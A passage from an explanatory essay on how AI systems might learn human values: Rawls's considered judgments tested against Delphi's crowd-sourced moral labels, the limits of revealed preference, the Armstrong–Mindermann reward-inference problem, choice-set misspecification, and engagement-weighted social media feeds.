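Before deciding, the judge must look carefully into the facts and give everyone concerned a fair chance to present their side. Rawls says that someone who doesn't know the facts can reach a just decision only by chance.

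Ruth must also feel sure of her judgment. Rawls called this feeling "certitude" and distinguished it from certainty, which is a relation between a claim and its evidence, so she can have certitude and be wrong. He thought we could learn more from judgments that people feel are correct than from those that seem confused even to the people who make them.

The judgment has to be stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases in the same way. If a third of them would favour Dee, a third would favour Martin and the rest don't know, there is no considered judgment about the rota. Rawls saw no reason to be confident in a verdict that competent judges dispute.

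Finally, the judgment must be intuitive, meaning that the judge didn't reach it by consciously and systematically applying an ethical principle. Ruth can think for a week, and she can use a common-sense rule, such as that people should keep their promises. But if she works out her answer from utilitarianism, nobody can use that answer to test utilitarianism.

Rawls then wanted what he called an explication of these judgments, a set of principles in ordinary language that would lead a competent person to the same verdicts, case by case. He proposed seven such principles and applied them to the Inquisition, which had justified persecuting heretics by claiming that their teaching sent other people to hell. One of the principles allows interference with a person's claim only where evidence supports the expected harm to others, and no such evidence existed, so the persecution was unjust.

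Rawls tested principles by more than their fit with considered judgments. He also asked whether people would freely accept a principle in open discussion, whether it could resolve cases they found hard, and whether it could prevail over some of the considered judgments themselves. If people compare a judgment with a principle and conclude that the judgment was mistaken, they keep the principle.

Ruth's answer about her quiet afternoon contains no considered judgments in Rawls's 1951 sense. Her mother's company and a decent night's sleep are her own interests, and her remark about kindness isn't a verdict on a case. The answer may still be an excellent record of what she values. Rawls designed his conditions to find out what is just between people, so a value learner meant to find out what matters to Ruth can't adopt them unchanged.

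### What *A Theory of Justice* kept

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971 and revised in 1999, Rawls gives a much shorter list. He sets aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain one way or the other. He therefore keeps the earlier requirements that people feel certain of their judgment and have no personal stake in it. He replaces the long description of the competent judge with a presumption that the person has the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly.

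Rawls no longer requires judges to agree, and he says that for the purposes of the book only the views of the author and the reader count. He also no longer requires judgments to concern actual disputes, and he came to accept considered judgments "at all levels of generality" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Ruth's remark about kindness could now count.

Rawls could loosen the conditions a judgment had to meet because he had come to rely more on reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of judgments and principles until they agree. This process may later remove a bad judgment that met the looser conditions. A later section covers how well such procedures remove bad inputs.

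### Delphi's 1.7 million labels

Seventy years after Rawls's paper, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (*Delphi*, 2021) trained a language model to predict moral judgments of everyday situations. The model, Delphi, classifies killing a bear as wrong, including when it's done to please a child, but as acceptable when it's done to save a child. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) presents Rawls's 1951 procedure as foreshadowing this method. According to the paper, Rawls wanted to put many moral scenarios to various people and look for patterns in their judgments, but the technology of his time made this impossible on a large scale.

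That summary leaves out most of Rawls's paper, including the competent judge and the seven conditions meant to exclude most judgments. It also credits Rawls's later work with the idea that principles may correct judgments, which is already in the 1951 paper. Rawls wanted principles that an ordinary person could read and apply, whereas Delphi produces verdicts from a network with 11 billion parameters.

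Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combine datasets that other projects had collected. The largest by far is Social Chemistry, which accounts for about 1.5 million examples. Its makers took one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums, the *Dear Abby* advice column and a corpus of very short stories. One of the forums, "Am I the Asshole?", invites people to describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Paid online workers then wrote 292,000 rules of thumb for 104,000 situations. Each rule pairs an action with a judgment, such as that it's rude to run the blender at five in the morning.

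The other sources work differently.

- In Moral Stories (144,000 examples), workers received a norm and wrote one action that respects it and one that breaks it. Delphi's developers labelled the first good and the second bad.
- Social Bias Frames (28,000) consists of social media posts that workers had marked for offensive or lewd content. The developers turned "offensive" into "bad".
- ETHICS (21,000) supplied short scenarios with a verdict on each, and its makers deliberately avoided divisive topics.
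- A fifth source, Scruples, supplied 28,296 pairs of actions in the 2021 version, with workers choosing the less ethical of the two.

The total in 2021 was 1,670,620 examples, but people made far fewer judgments, because software produced many of the examples. It rephrased actions as questions, attached them to situations, and varied grammar and punctuation. It also reversed rules, turning "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and labeling the new statement false. On average, each of Social Chemistry's 292,000 rules became about five training examples. Generating variants is a sensible way to make a model robust to wording, but for Rawls's purposes five versions of one worker's opinion count as one opinion.

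The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Jiang and colleagues had no direct access to them and relied on the original papers' reports, which suggest that the workers were mostly educated, white and American.

The 2025 paper reports that Delphi agreed with the labels on 92.8% of examples held back from training. OpenAI's GPT-3 reached 60.2%, or 82.8% after seeing some examples, and GPT-4 reached 79.5% without any. Delphi had the advantage of training on the same collection. The scoring was also generous because it merged "good" with "discretionary", the class for actions that are up to the individual. In the 2021 results for situations, test accuracy was 92.6% with these two classes merged and 79.6% with all three separate. Delphi was much better at telling bad from not bad than at telling good from merely allowed, and a system meant to represent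 what people value needs to do both.

### The labels against Rawls's tests

The tests apply to judgments that people made, so the machine-made variants drop out at once. The table considers the human judgments behind them.

| Rawls's test | The judgments behind Delphi's labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No consequences for the judge | Workers judged strangers who could not punish them, though some may have guessed at the answer the researchers wanted | Pass |
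| No personal gain | Workers had no interest in who won the quarrel | Pass |
| An actual conflict, preferably from ordinary life | The topics are ordinary. Forum posts and advice letters describe real disputes, but the stories are invented and many entries involve no conflict | Some pass |
| Careful inquiry, with both sides heard | Workers on Social Chemistry saw one sentence, often based on one party's account | Fail |
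| Felt certainty | The labels do not record how sure a worker was | Cannot be checked |
| Stability across judges and times | ETHICS avoided divisive cases. Elsewhere the labels do not show whether other workers, or the same worker a month later, would agree | Cannot be checked for most |
| Not derived from principles | In Moral Stories the label follows from a norm that the writer was given. How the Social Chemistry workers reasoned is unknown | Fail for Moral Stories; cannot be checked for most others |

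The two clear passes and the clear failure have the same cause, which is that the worker has no connection to either party. This makes her impartial about a blender in a stranger's kitchen, but it also leaves her no way to find out that the person running it was making a feed for a sick baby, whereas Ruth could ask Dee and Martin.

The test about principles is less of a problem for Social Chemistry than it first appears. Its workers wrote general rules, but Rawls allowed judges to use common-sense rules, and "don't run the blender at five in the morning" is one of those rather than a theory of ethics. Social Bias Frames has a more basic problem. A worker who marks a post as lewd hasn't judged whether posting it was wrong, so there is no moral judgment to test.

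Nobody checked whether the workers were competent in Rawls's sense. Most probably met his modest standard of intelligence. We don't know whether they tried to imagine what the interests in a case meant to the people who had them, and a one-sentence prompt gave them little information for doing so.

### The critics and the replies

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, raise several of these problems without using Rawls's list. Delphi rates drinking soy milk with a soy allergy as bad, which is true as medical advice. It outputs "you shouldn't" both for a Mormon drinking coffee and for a pregnant woman drinking it, although one answer presumably reflects a religious rule and the other a health concern. They also cite an experiment by Francis and colleagues (2016), in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual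 reality than on paper. This supports Rawls's suspicion of hypothetical cases, though a simulation is also hypothetical.

Talat and colleagues object mainly to averaging moral opinions. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the mean can come close because the ox has an actual weight. They think treating morality this way is a category error, since societies work out their ethics through debate and dissent, and the average opinion at any moment may be a prejudice. Their example is hostility to Roma people, a majority view in parts of Europe.

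Rawls avoids part of this objection because he didn't average judgments. If competent judges split 60 to 40, a system that follows the majority records the majority's view, while Rawls records nothing. But his stability test doesn't exclude a prejudice that almost everybody shares. Only his requirements for the judge could do that, since a person who had seriously imagined what eviction means to a Roma family would be less likely to approve of the eviction. Delphi's data do less to meet these requirements than to meet his other tests.

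Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tried to find out whose morality Delphi had learned. They gave it standard psychological questionnaires, rewriting most items several times because Delphi is sensitive to wording. It ranked personal autonomy above religious and communal duties, and care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. It agreed with every item that treats all people's welfare as equally important and with none that justifies harming someone for the greater good. They concluded that this resembles the outlook of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, the kind of people who did most of the labelling.

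The fit is good but not perfect. People who put autonomy first tend to tolerate acts that are disgusting but harmless, such as a family eating its dead dog, but Delphi condemned the acts in all five stories of this kind. It approved of diverting a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five, contrary to what its other answers predicted. It also called 11 of 16 breaches of convention wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. Human respondents had rated such breaches an average of 0.2 on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4.

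The evidence that the labellers caused Delphi's outlook is weaker than the evidence of the outlook itself. None of the datasets reported the workers' politics, so Fraser and colleagues inferred them from studies of Mechanical Turk in general. They also had no second Delphi, trained on labels from older or more conservative people, for comparison. Some of Delphi's outlook might come from the web text its underlying model had already been trained on. Still, if the labellers did shape the result, values constructed from these data would poorly fit Ruth's mother and most of her congregation.

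In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi reflects a limited slice of the population and does badly on other cultures. For instance, Delphi labels eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there consider it unclean. The researchers say they publish the judgments without endorsing them, and that Delphi isn't ready to guide anyone's daily decisions.

They answer the soy milk objection by saying that recent moral psychology finds no coherent distinction between moral and conventional norms, so they included both kinds on purpose. That may justify including the ketchup example, but not an allergy, which is neither a moral matter nor a convention. To critics who say that morality varies too much for a machine to learn, they reply that researchers in law, anthropology and psychology have found important similarities between people's moral systems. This is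 a fair answer to the claim that no shared judgments exist, but it doesn't show that the judgments in the Norm Bank are the shared ones.

They also tested Delphi for bias, using 8,094 statements that give one of 38 human rights to one of 213 groups, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi got 1.3% of all the statements wrong, and 6.07% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When "have" was changed to "should have", the overall error rate fell to 0.2%, so many of the errors may concern how the world is rather than how it ought to be. A second model, Delphi+, was also trained on judgments of queries from Delphi's public website, many of them about race, gender and other identities. Its error rates were 0.7% with "have" and 0.1% with "should have". For these added judgments, however, workers saw Delphi's answer and corrected it if they thought it wrong, which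 is a weaker check than asking for their judgment before showing them the answer.

Another version combined Delphi's predictions with ten moral rules from a book by the philosopher Bernard Gert. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on difficult queries from the website and fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues present this as a step towards Rawls's mature view, in which people revise their principles and judgments in light of each other. But this version used the rules to correct Delphi's judgments without using any judgments to revise the rules.

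Delphi's researchers defend working from the bottom up because it leaves less room for their own values. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that collecting other people's judgments only moves the value-laden choices, since someone still decides whose judgments count, how to elicit them and how to combine them. Delphi supports this argument, because counting an offensive post as a bad action was a moral decision. That decision is harder to notice in a conversion template than in a list of principles. Rawls's tests also contain many moral decisions, but he stated them and gave his reasons.

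### Why trust considered judgments at all?

A dataset that passed every test would still face an older objection. In 1974 Peter Singer suggested that many of our intuitive moral judgments may be left over from abandoned religions, warped views of sex, and customs that once helped groups survive. On Singer's alternative, as Edward (2023) summarises it, a theory that follows from self-evident propositions is true however many intuitions it conflicts with, so there is no reason to revise it to fit them. Richard Brandt objected that making judgments and principles agree doesn't justify them, because coherence can't give credibility to judgments that had none to begin with.

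The usual reply is that every inquiry has to start somewhere. In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight argues that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have little choice but to appeal to human judgment of some kind. Singer's axioms also depend on judgment, since somebody has to find them self-evident. Scientists likewise began with observations they could not independently verify, and later rejected many of them.

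This reply shows only that a procedure needs some starting material, and Ruth's clicks are that too. To prefer her considered judgments, we need a reason to think they are better, and Rawls's tests are meant to supply one. People who are frightened, bribed or ill-informed make mistakes about all sorts of things, so judgments made without fear, bribes or ignorance are probably less mistaken. That doesn't answer Singer completely, because a calm, impartial and well-informed person can still have inherited a taboo.

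Constructivists can partly answer the objection. If there are no independent facts about value, Ruth's judgments don't need a record of matching them, and for Humeans it is enough that the judgments are really hers. But Rawls defended several of his tests by saying that they select the judgments most likely to be correct. Humeans who give up that idea of correctness lose their reason for demanding agreement between judges, because Ruth's values needn't be Martin's. They would also have to readmit judgments about Ruth's own interests. They could keep the requirement of factual knowledge, since a judgment that rests on a mistake about the rota may not express what Ruth cares about, and they would still want her judgments to be stable over time.

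### Could any large dataset pass?

Together, the 1951 tests probably exclude every large collection of moral judgments that anyone has used to train an AI. Jury verdicts come closer to passing than most records. They concern actual disputes, and the jurors have heard both sides, have no stake, and in criminal trials are supposed to be sure. But jurors apply the law as the judge explains it and mostly decide what happened.

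*Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues against selecting considered judgments in advance and leaves the sorting to the method itself. That is more plausible for a philosopher revising her own views, who can remember that she was tired or annoyed when she formed one of them, than for a value learner that has a million labels and no information about the state people were in when they gave them.

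However, several of the tests would be easy to record. A project could ask workers how sure they are, ask them about the same case again a month later, and show them both parties' accounts. It could then give more weight to judgments that meet more of the conditions, without requiring all seven. The measured instability of moral judgments, discussed in a later section, suggests that many would change when workers see the case again.

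Inquiry is the slowest condition to meet, because it requires hearing both sides of an actual dispute. But the dataset may not have to be large. In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with 0.1% of its training examples (roughly 1,400), compared with about 93% with all of them. Delphi had already trained on general common-sense questions, and it was predicting hasty judgments, so considered judgments on harder cases might take more examples. Even ten times as many would be 14,000 cases, and courts, ombudsmen and workplace mediators hear far more disputes than that every year.

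## Choices: why behaviour alone does not show what a person values

Considered judgments take time to collect, but people make choices all day, and shops, phones and bank cards record many of them. Economists have used such records for most of a century. If choices showed what people value, a value learner would already have nearly all the data it needed.

### The case for revealed preference

Suppose Ruth drives ninety minutes every Sunday to see her mother. The drive is better evidence that she values her mother's company than if she told a friend so, because saying it takes little effort and the drive takes up most of a day off. Choices also force people to trade one thing against another. Almost everyone claims to value health, family and honesty, and we learn which matters more to someone when she has to give one of them up. Observing choices also avoids asking people questions whose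 wording might change their answers.

Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces the economists' version to Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 wanted to rid economics of utility because nobody could measure it. Samuelson put conditions on choices instead. The basic condition is that someone who takes apples when she could have had pears doesn't take pears on another day when she could have had apples. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that a stronger condition gives the same predictions about demand as a theory that starts from utility. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices, and economists now use such functions to predict choices they haven't observed.

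Beck distinguishes this research programme from two bolder claims, that choices are the only evidence economists should use and that a preference simply is a pattern in someone's choices. Dietrich and List (2012) say in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that behaviourism of this kind is still the orthodoxy in economics, though psychologists and linguists gave it up long ago. Its defenders say that it lets economists avoid a risky inference from behaviour to states of mind, and that it works whatever goes on in people's heads. Beck replies that economists can have the second advantage while treating preferences as mental states, if they define those states by what they cause and not by how the brain produces them.

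This argument may not matter to an economist who only wants to forecast the demand for pears, but it matters to a constructivist. Her procedure takes evaluative attitudes as input, so she has to infer states of mind from people's choices.

### What else goes into a choice

To infer a person's preference from a choice, we need to know what she believed when she made it, and we can't learn that from the choice alone. In an example Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, thinking it's avocado. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would make bad predictions about what she'll choose to eat next.

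Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concludes that economists should abandon the concept of revealed preference. He thinks its defenders reasonably wanted economics to be testable but mistook that demand for a ban on mentioning unobservable states of mind. Philosophers also object that if a preference is just a choice, it can't explain that choice. "She ordered falafel because she prefers vegetarian food" would then only restate that she ordered it.

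Amartya Sen remarks that choice may reflect "a compromise among a variety of considerations", of which the chooser's own welfare may be only one (quoted in Daniel Little, *Amartya Sen's commitments*, 2012). In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes you feel ill, you act from sympathy when you try to stop it, and success will make you feel better. Commitment is being ready to act because you think torture is wrong, even though hearing about it doesn't make you feel any worse off. Sen went further in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), arguing that people can follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals include other people's good.

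Suppose Ruth hates working on Christmas Day but does it because she thinks it's fair to let both her technicians stay at home. An economist of the kind Sen criticised would record that she prefers working at Christmas. Her choice does come from something she values, so a constructivist would want it in the data. But a value learner that recorded it as a liking for Christmas shifts would assign her another one next year.

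Other choices show even less about what a person values. Ruth catches the 38 bus because she has caught it for years, although the new tram is faster. She chose her flat from the three she could afford, and she didn't like any of them.

A believer in revealed preference can explain apparent inconsistency by describing the options more finely. In Thoma's example, someone drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants steady nerves. Her choices look inconsistent until we replace "coffee" and "tea" with "coffee on a relaxed day" and "tea before a meeting". This works, but somebody has to decide which circumstances belong in the description. With fine enough descriptions we could make any behaviour look consistent, and we would then learn nothing from its consistency.

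### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this worry into a mathematical result. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function R gives a number to each act in each situation, according to how good it is by the person's own lights. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all her intelligence, biases and bad habits. Her policy π is what she would do in every situation, and

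p(R) = π

An observer sees only a person's policy π and has to infer their reward function R from it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so more observation cannot help.

Martin is on a diet, but he eats a slice of cake in the staff room. At least four pairs of reward (what he values) and planner (how he turns what he values into choices) would explain this.

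| Reading | How Martin chooses | Reward for eating | Reward for refusing | How to help him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the higher reward | +1 | 0 | Bring more cake |
| Anti-rational | Takes the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Take the cake away |
| Repeating | Does what he does, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Nothing helps or harms |
| Short-sighted | Takes the higher reward, but counts later effects at half their weight | +2 now, −3 later | 0 | Take the cake away |

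Most people would choose the short-sighted reading. Eating the cake is worth −1 to Martin overall, but at four o'clock it seems to him to be worth 2 − 1.5 = +0.5, so he eats it.

Suppose that when Martin orders lunch a day ahead he picks fruit. The short-sighted reading predicts this, because the pleasure and the drawback of cake are now both in the future. He halves both, gets 1 − 1.5, and leaves the cake. The other readings can explain the choice too. Rational Martin likes cake he takes on the spot and dislikes cake he ordered yesterday. Anti-rational Martin has the opposite tastes and gets both decisions wrong. Repeating Martin has one more item on his list. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and output the behaviour regardless.

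The anti-rational reading matches the sensible one on this slice of cake, but it can still be dangerous, because the general method reverses both the sensible planner and the sensible reward. Martin looks both ways before he crosses the road. On the reversed reading, he wants to be run over and keeps failing, so an AI that acted on that reward would try to get him killed.

The AI also cannot guarantee low regret by acting cautiously. Regret here is the reward a person loses because the AI did something other than the best thing. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the AI does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function consistent with everything it has seen.

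### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. That rule seems to clearly exclude the theory that Martin is anti-rational and secretly wishes to be hit by a car.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Applying the planner to the reward in any explanation of Martin's behaviour produces that behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. If we add a line to that program that makes the planner ignore rewards, and set all rewards to zero, we get repeating Martin, which is within a few symbols of the minimum. Another short explanation gives Martin a reward of 1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that chooses the highest immediate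 reward. A third reverses both parts, giving him a reward of -1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that chooses the lowest immediate reward.

The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify which of Martin's acts are mistakes and how bad each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner would have to give the size of this effect for that person, explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and do the same for hundreds of other biases.

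This half of the argument is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann label it a conjecture. They show that the sensible explanation is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the behaviour, which is complicated too. Perhaps the shortest way to describe everything Martin would do is to describe what he cares about and how he goes wrong. If so, the other three explanations would have to contain the sensible one and would be slightly longer. Similarly, physicists could say that the laws of nature are "whatever happens, happens", but nobody thinks this ruins their search for simple laws.

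The reversed explanation survives this objection. It differs from the sensible one by only two minus signs, so the two are almost equally simple, and which is simpler can depend on the programming language we use. They also predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no experiment on Martin's behaviour could tell them apart. An AI still has to choose between them, because they disagree about whether it should help Martin across the road.

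### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the AI needs a "normative assumption" to choose between such explanations. This is an assumption about what people's rewards are like or what counts as rational, and nobody can deduce it from observing them. They see this as a case of David Hume's point that no description of how things are settles how they ought to be. For a constructivist, such an assumption helps to determine what Martin's values are. It is part of the procedure for constructing them, so it needs the same defence as the rest of the procedure.

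A natural reply is that we already have these assumptions. When Martin groans and asks why he ate that, Dee doesn't wonder whether he eats cake in order to groan. People make such judgments about one another all day, and they often agree. Armstrong's *Normative assumptions* describes how subtle these judgments can be. Shoppers might offer more after seeing a high random number, after the vendor compliments them instead of insulting them, or after the vendor does so in an exchange broadcast to the world. The behaviour is the same in all three cases, but Armstrong classifies the first as a bias, the last as perfectly rational, and the second as somewhere in between.

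The reply is right about Martin and the cake, but making it concedes the main point, because Dee's knowledge of people is an extra input that she did not get from Martin's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly say that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. In 2017 it was hard to see how anyone would write all this down for a machine. Supplying it is much easier now that language models have learned a great deal of ordinary psychology from text, but a developer still has to decide that the system should defer to that psychology.

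Ordinary psychology also varies. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, from 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices between gambles were rational. People disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

An alternative, proposed in the discussion under the essay *What is ambitious value learning?*, is to learn first how people say they want their lives to go, and let that guide the rest of the learning. This assumes that people can be mistaken in anything they do, but not in what they say about how they want to live. Ruth's answer to her friend would then count for more than years of her bank statements. A commenter replies that this is better than most such assumptions but might still be false. People who say they don't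 want an AI to argue with them about their values might have been better off if it had.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside the person. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. Either she wants his money and thinks her cards are better, or she wants to flatter him by losing and thinks, from his confident manner, that his cards are better. The two rewards are exact opposites in that hand, and both fit her call. If we could see that she had worked from the cards and ignored Bob's manner, we would know that she wanted the money. That requires knowing what each process in her brain represents, a problem Armstrong took up in his later work on mental models, which a later section covers.

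### Reading every act as a noisy choice

Engineers mostly did without the inside view and chose a simple assumption about the planner. By 2020 they had methods for learning rewards from demonstrations, comparisons, spoken instructions and shoves, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that most of these fit the Boltzmann model from the first section. For a person who picks an option c from a set C, it reads:

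P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / (sum of exp(β·r(c′)) over every option c′ in C)

Here r is the reward, and β is again the person's reliability. Jeon and colleagues added a recipe for applying the model to acts that don't look like choices. It needs the set of options and a "grounding", a rule that translates each option into something the robot could do. For example, someone who switches a robot off chose between pressing the button and leaving it alone. Pressing it translates into "what the robot had done so far, then nothing", and leaving it alone into "what the robot was about to do". The robot can infer that she gave the first a higher reward than the second. Jeon and colleagues apply the recipe even to shoes lined up by a front door, since somebody could have left them in a heap.

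The formula has a normative assumption built in. Reversing the signs of both β and r leaves every probability unchanged. Researchers assume that β is positive, which is very reasonable but rules out anti-rational Martin without any evidence from him.

The assumption about noise is less reasonable. Suppose there is fruit next to the cake, and Martin takes the cake on 18 afternoons out of 20. The odds are nine to one, so the best fit makes β times the difference in reward about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9) in favour of cake. Further weeks at the same rate will only make this estimate more certain. The formula allows for slips but treats them as random, whereas Martin's all go in the same direction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make this objection more generally: people depart from the best choice in systematic ways, such as fearing losses more than they welcome equal gains. Developers can add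 such biases to the model, but only those that psychologists have discovered.

### The options the person didn't take

Everything we infer from the formula also depends on C, and C is often a guess. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge the risk of guessing wrong. When a person compares two options on a screen, we know what the options were, but we have no list of what else Martin could have done at four o'clock.

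Suppose β = 1 and the AI initially considers two hypotheses about Martin equally likely. Under the first, he is indifferent to his diet, and cake is worth 2 to him, fruit 0 and going hungry −2. Under the second, he is serious about his diet, and fruit is worth 2, cake 0 and going hungry −2. Martin then eats the cake.

- Suppose the options were cake and fruit. An indifferent Martin would take the cake 88% of the time and a serious one 12% of the time. The AI should now be 88% confident that he doesn't care about his diet.
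- Suppose the options were cake and nothing until the end of his shift. An indifferent Martin would take the cake 98% of the time, and a serious one 88%. The AI's confidence that he doesn't care should rise only from 50% to 53%.

If the fruit bowl was empty and the AI didn't know it, the AI has drawn a strong conclusion from almost no evidence.

A person may also fail to notice an available option. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she never noticed the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

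They measured the damage in simulations. A simulated person showed a robot the best route she could take across a grid with patches of lava and a goal in one corner, and the robot inferred how much she minded the lava. The robot's assumption about which routes she could have chosen was wrong in various ways. The median loss was zero in every category of error, because the robot usually behaved as it would have with the right assumption, but the average loss varied a great deal. In the worst category, the robot wrongly thought she could have taken the best route, and it also overlooked some routes she could have taken. The loss there could be ten times the maximum in the neighbouring categories, and in the extreme case the robot learned the opposite of what she wanted.

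Freedman and colleagues also simulated a more realistic mistake, in which a person took "goal" to mean the place where a route must end. She therefore considered only routes that ended there, all of which crossed lava. The robot assumed she had considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava. It then behaved worse than it would have if it had known which routes she had considered.

These are toy worlds, and the simulated person always picked the best route she knew of, so her values are easier to infer than Martin's. One result is more encouraging. The robot's errors cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either set of options and the robot is as likely to assume too many options as too few. In real life the errors may well lean one way, because a system that has the shop's whole catalogue will tend to assume that people saw more than they did.

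### Throwing out the bad choices

Some economists accept most of this and still want to work from choices. The best-known proposal came from Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel in the late 2000s. They count one thing as better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when she could have the first. Martin takes cake at four o'clock and fruit when he orders ahead, so neither counts as better for him. To rank more options, they let the economist exclude choices when there is evidence that the person misread the situation. In their example, an American visitor to Britain looks left and steps in front of a car coming from the right, a choice that is not evidence of wanting to be hit.

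This is a sensible way to treat the visitor's choice, and it would also exclude Sam's choice of wasabi. Martin's choice of cake is harder to classify. He can see what it is and knows what it will do to his diet, so on a strict reading he hasn't misread anything and the choice counts. If we exclude it anyway, because he was tired or because the cake was right in front of him, we will conclude that fruit is better for him, but only because we decided not to count what he preferred in those conditions.

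In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden made a version of this objection to behavioural welfare economics in general. They argued that economists who correct people's choices assume there is an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that removing the errors will reveal what the agent wants. Psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. Someone might reason perfectly and still want cake more when it is at the front of the counter, because a change in what he wants isn't an error in reasoning.

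Bernheim and Rangel can answer that their method doesn't need consistent underlying preferences, since it can leave cake and fruit unranked. This is a good defence until we exclude some choices as mistakes, because we then need a standard for what the person was trying to do. The visitor's case is easy because she would tell us that she wanted to reach the other pavement. A Humean constructivist needn't believe in an inner rational agent either. Martin's standpoint can be divided, as Huck Finn's was, and it may follow from that standpoint that no answer about the cake is correct.

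Somebody still has to decide which choices to exclude. A bakery would exclude the lunches Martin ordered in advance, when he wasn't hungry and couldn't smell anything. His health insurer would exclude the slices he ate at four. Both could cite respectable psychology, since people do misjudge in advance how hungry they will be, and they do give in to what is in front of them. A developer who filters out purchases made after midnight is also taking a side, and nobody outside the company will see the code.

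Martin has the best claim to decide which of his choices represent him. If he says that the four o'clock slices don't, a constructivist has good reason to exclude them, but is then relying on his statement as well as his choices. Sometimes he might not need to say it. Suppose he asks Dee to hide the cake before he comes in. That is also a choice, one that involves some sacrifice, and it looks very much like a judgment on his other choices. But at ten past four he asks her where she put it, so his choices still conflict.

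## Clicks, replies and viewing time

Dee sees Martin eat one slice of cake a day, but a social media company can log hundreds of Ruth's reactions in a single night. It can record what she replied to, what she replayed and how long she paused before scrolling on. Researchers call these reactions engagement, and the big platforms rely on them to choose what she sees next. Several research teams have compared the resulting feeds with what users say they want or value.

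### How a feed turns reactions into a score

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. As Heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* describes the 2026 version, a model takes in a user's history of likes, replies, viewing time and blocks, and predicts how likely she is to react to a new post in each of many ways. The feed multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

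score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + … and so on for every other reaction

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* reports that platforms often change the weights and that Twitter's 2023 formula gave a high weight to negative feedback, such as pressing "not interested". In that year's code, a reply could weigh up to 27 times as much as a like. In the 2026 code, it weighs ten times as much, according to the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. This doesn't mean one reply is worth ten likes, because people reply much less often than they like, and without a larger weight the prediction of a reply would hardly affect the score.

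Suppose the feed has two posts for Ruth. One is a friend's photo of her allotment, which Ruth has a 10% chance of liking and a 0.5% chance of replying to. The other is a stranger's argument that pharmacies should turn away people who come in for methadone, which she has a 1% chance of liking and a 5% chance of replying to. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10, the friend's post scores 0.15 and the stranger's scores 0.51. The formula doesn't account for why Ruth would reply, and it ranks the stranger's post first whenever a reply has more than twice the weight of a like.

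### More viewing, less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform could fail its users even if it cared only about their happiness and not about advertising, because it would still judge their happiness by their behaviour. They compare the platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it to please the guest, who was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

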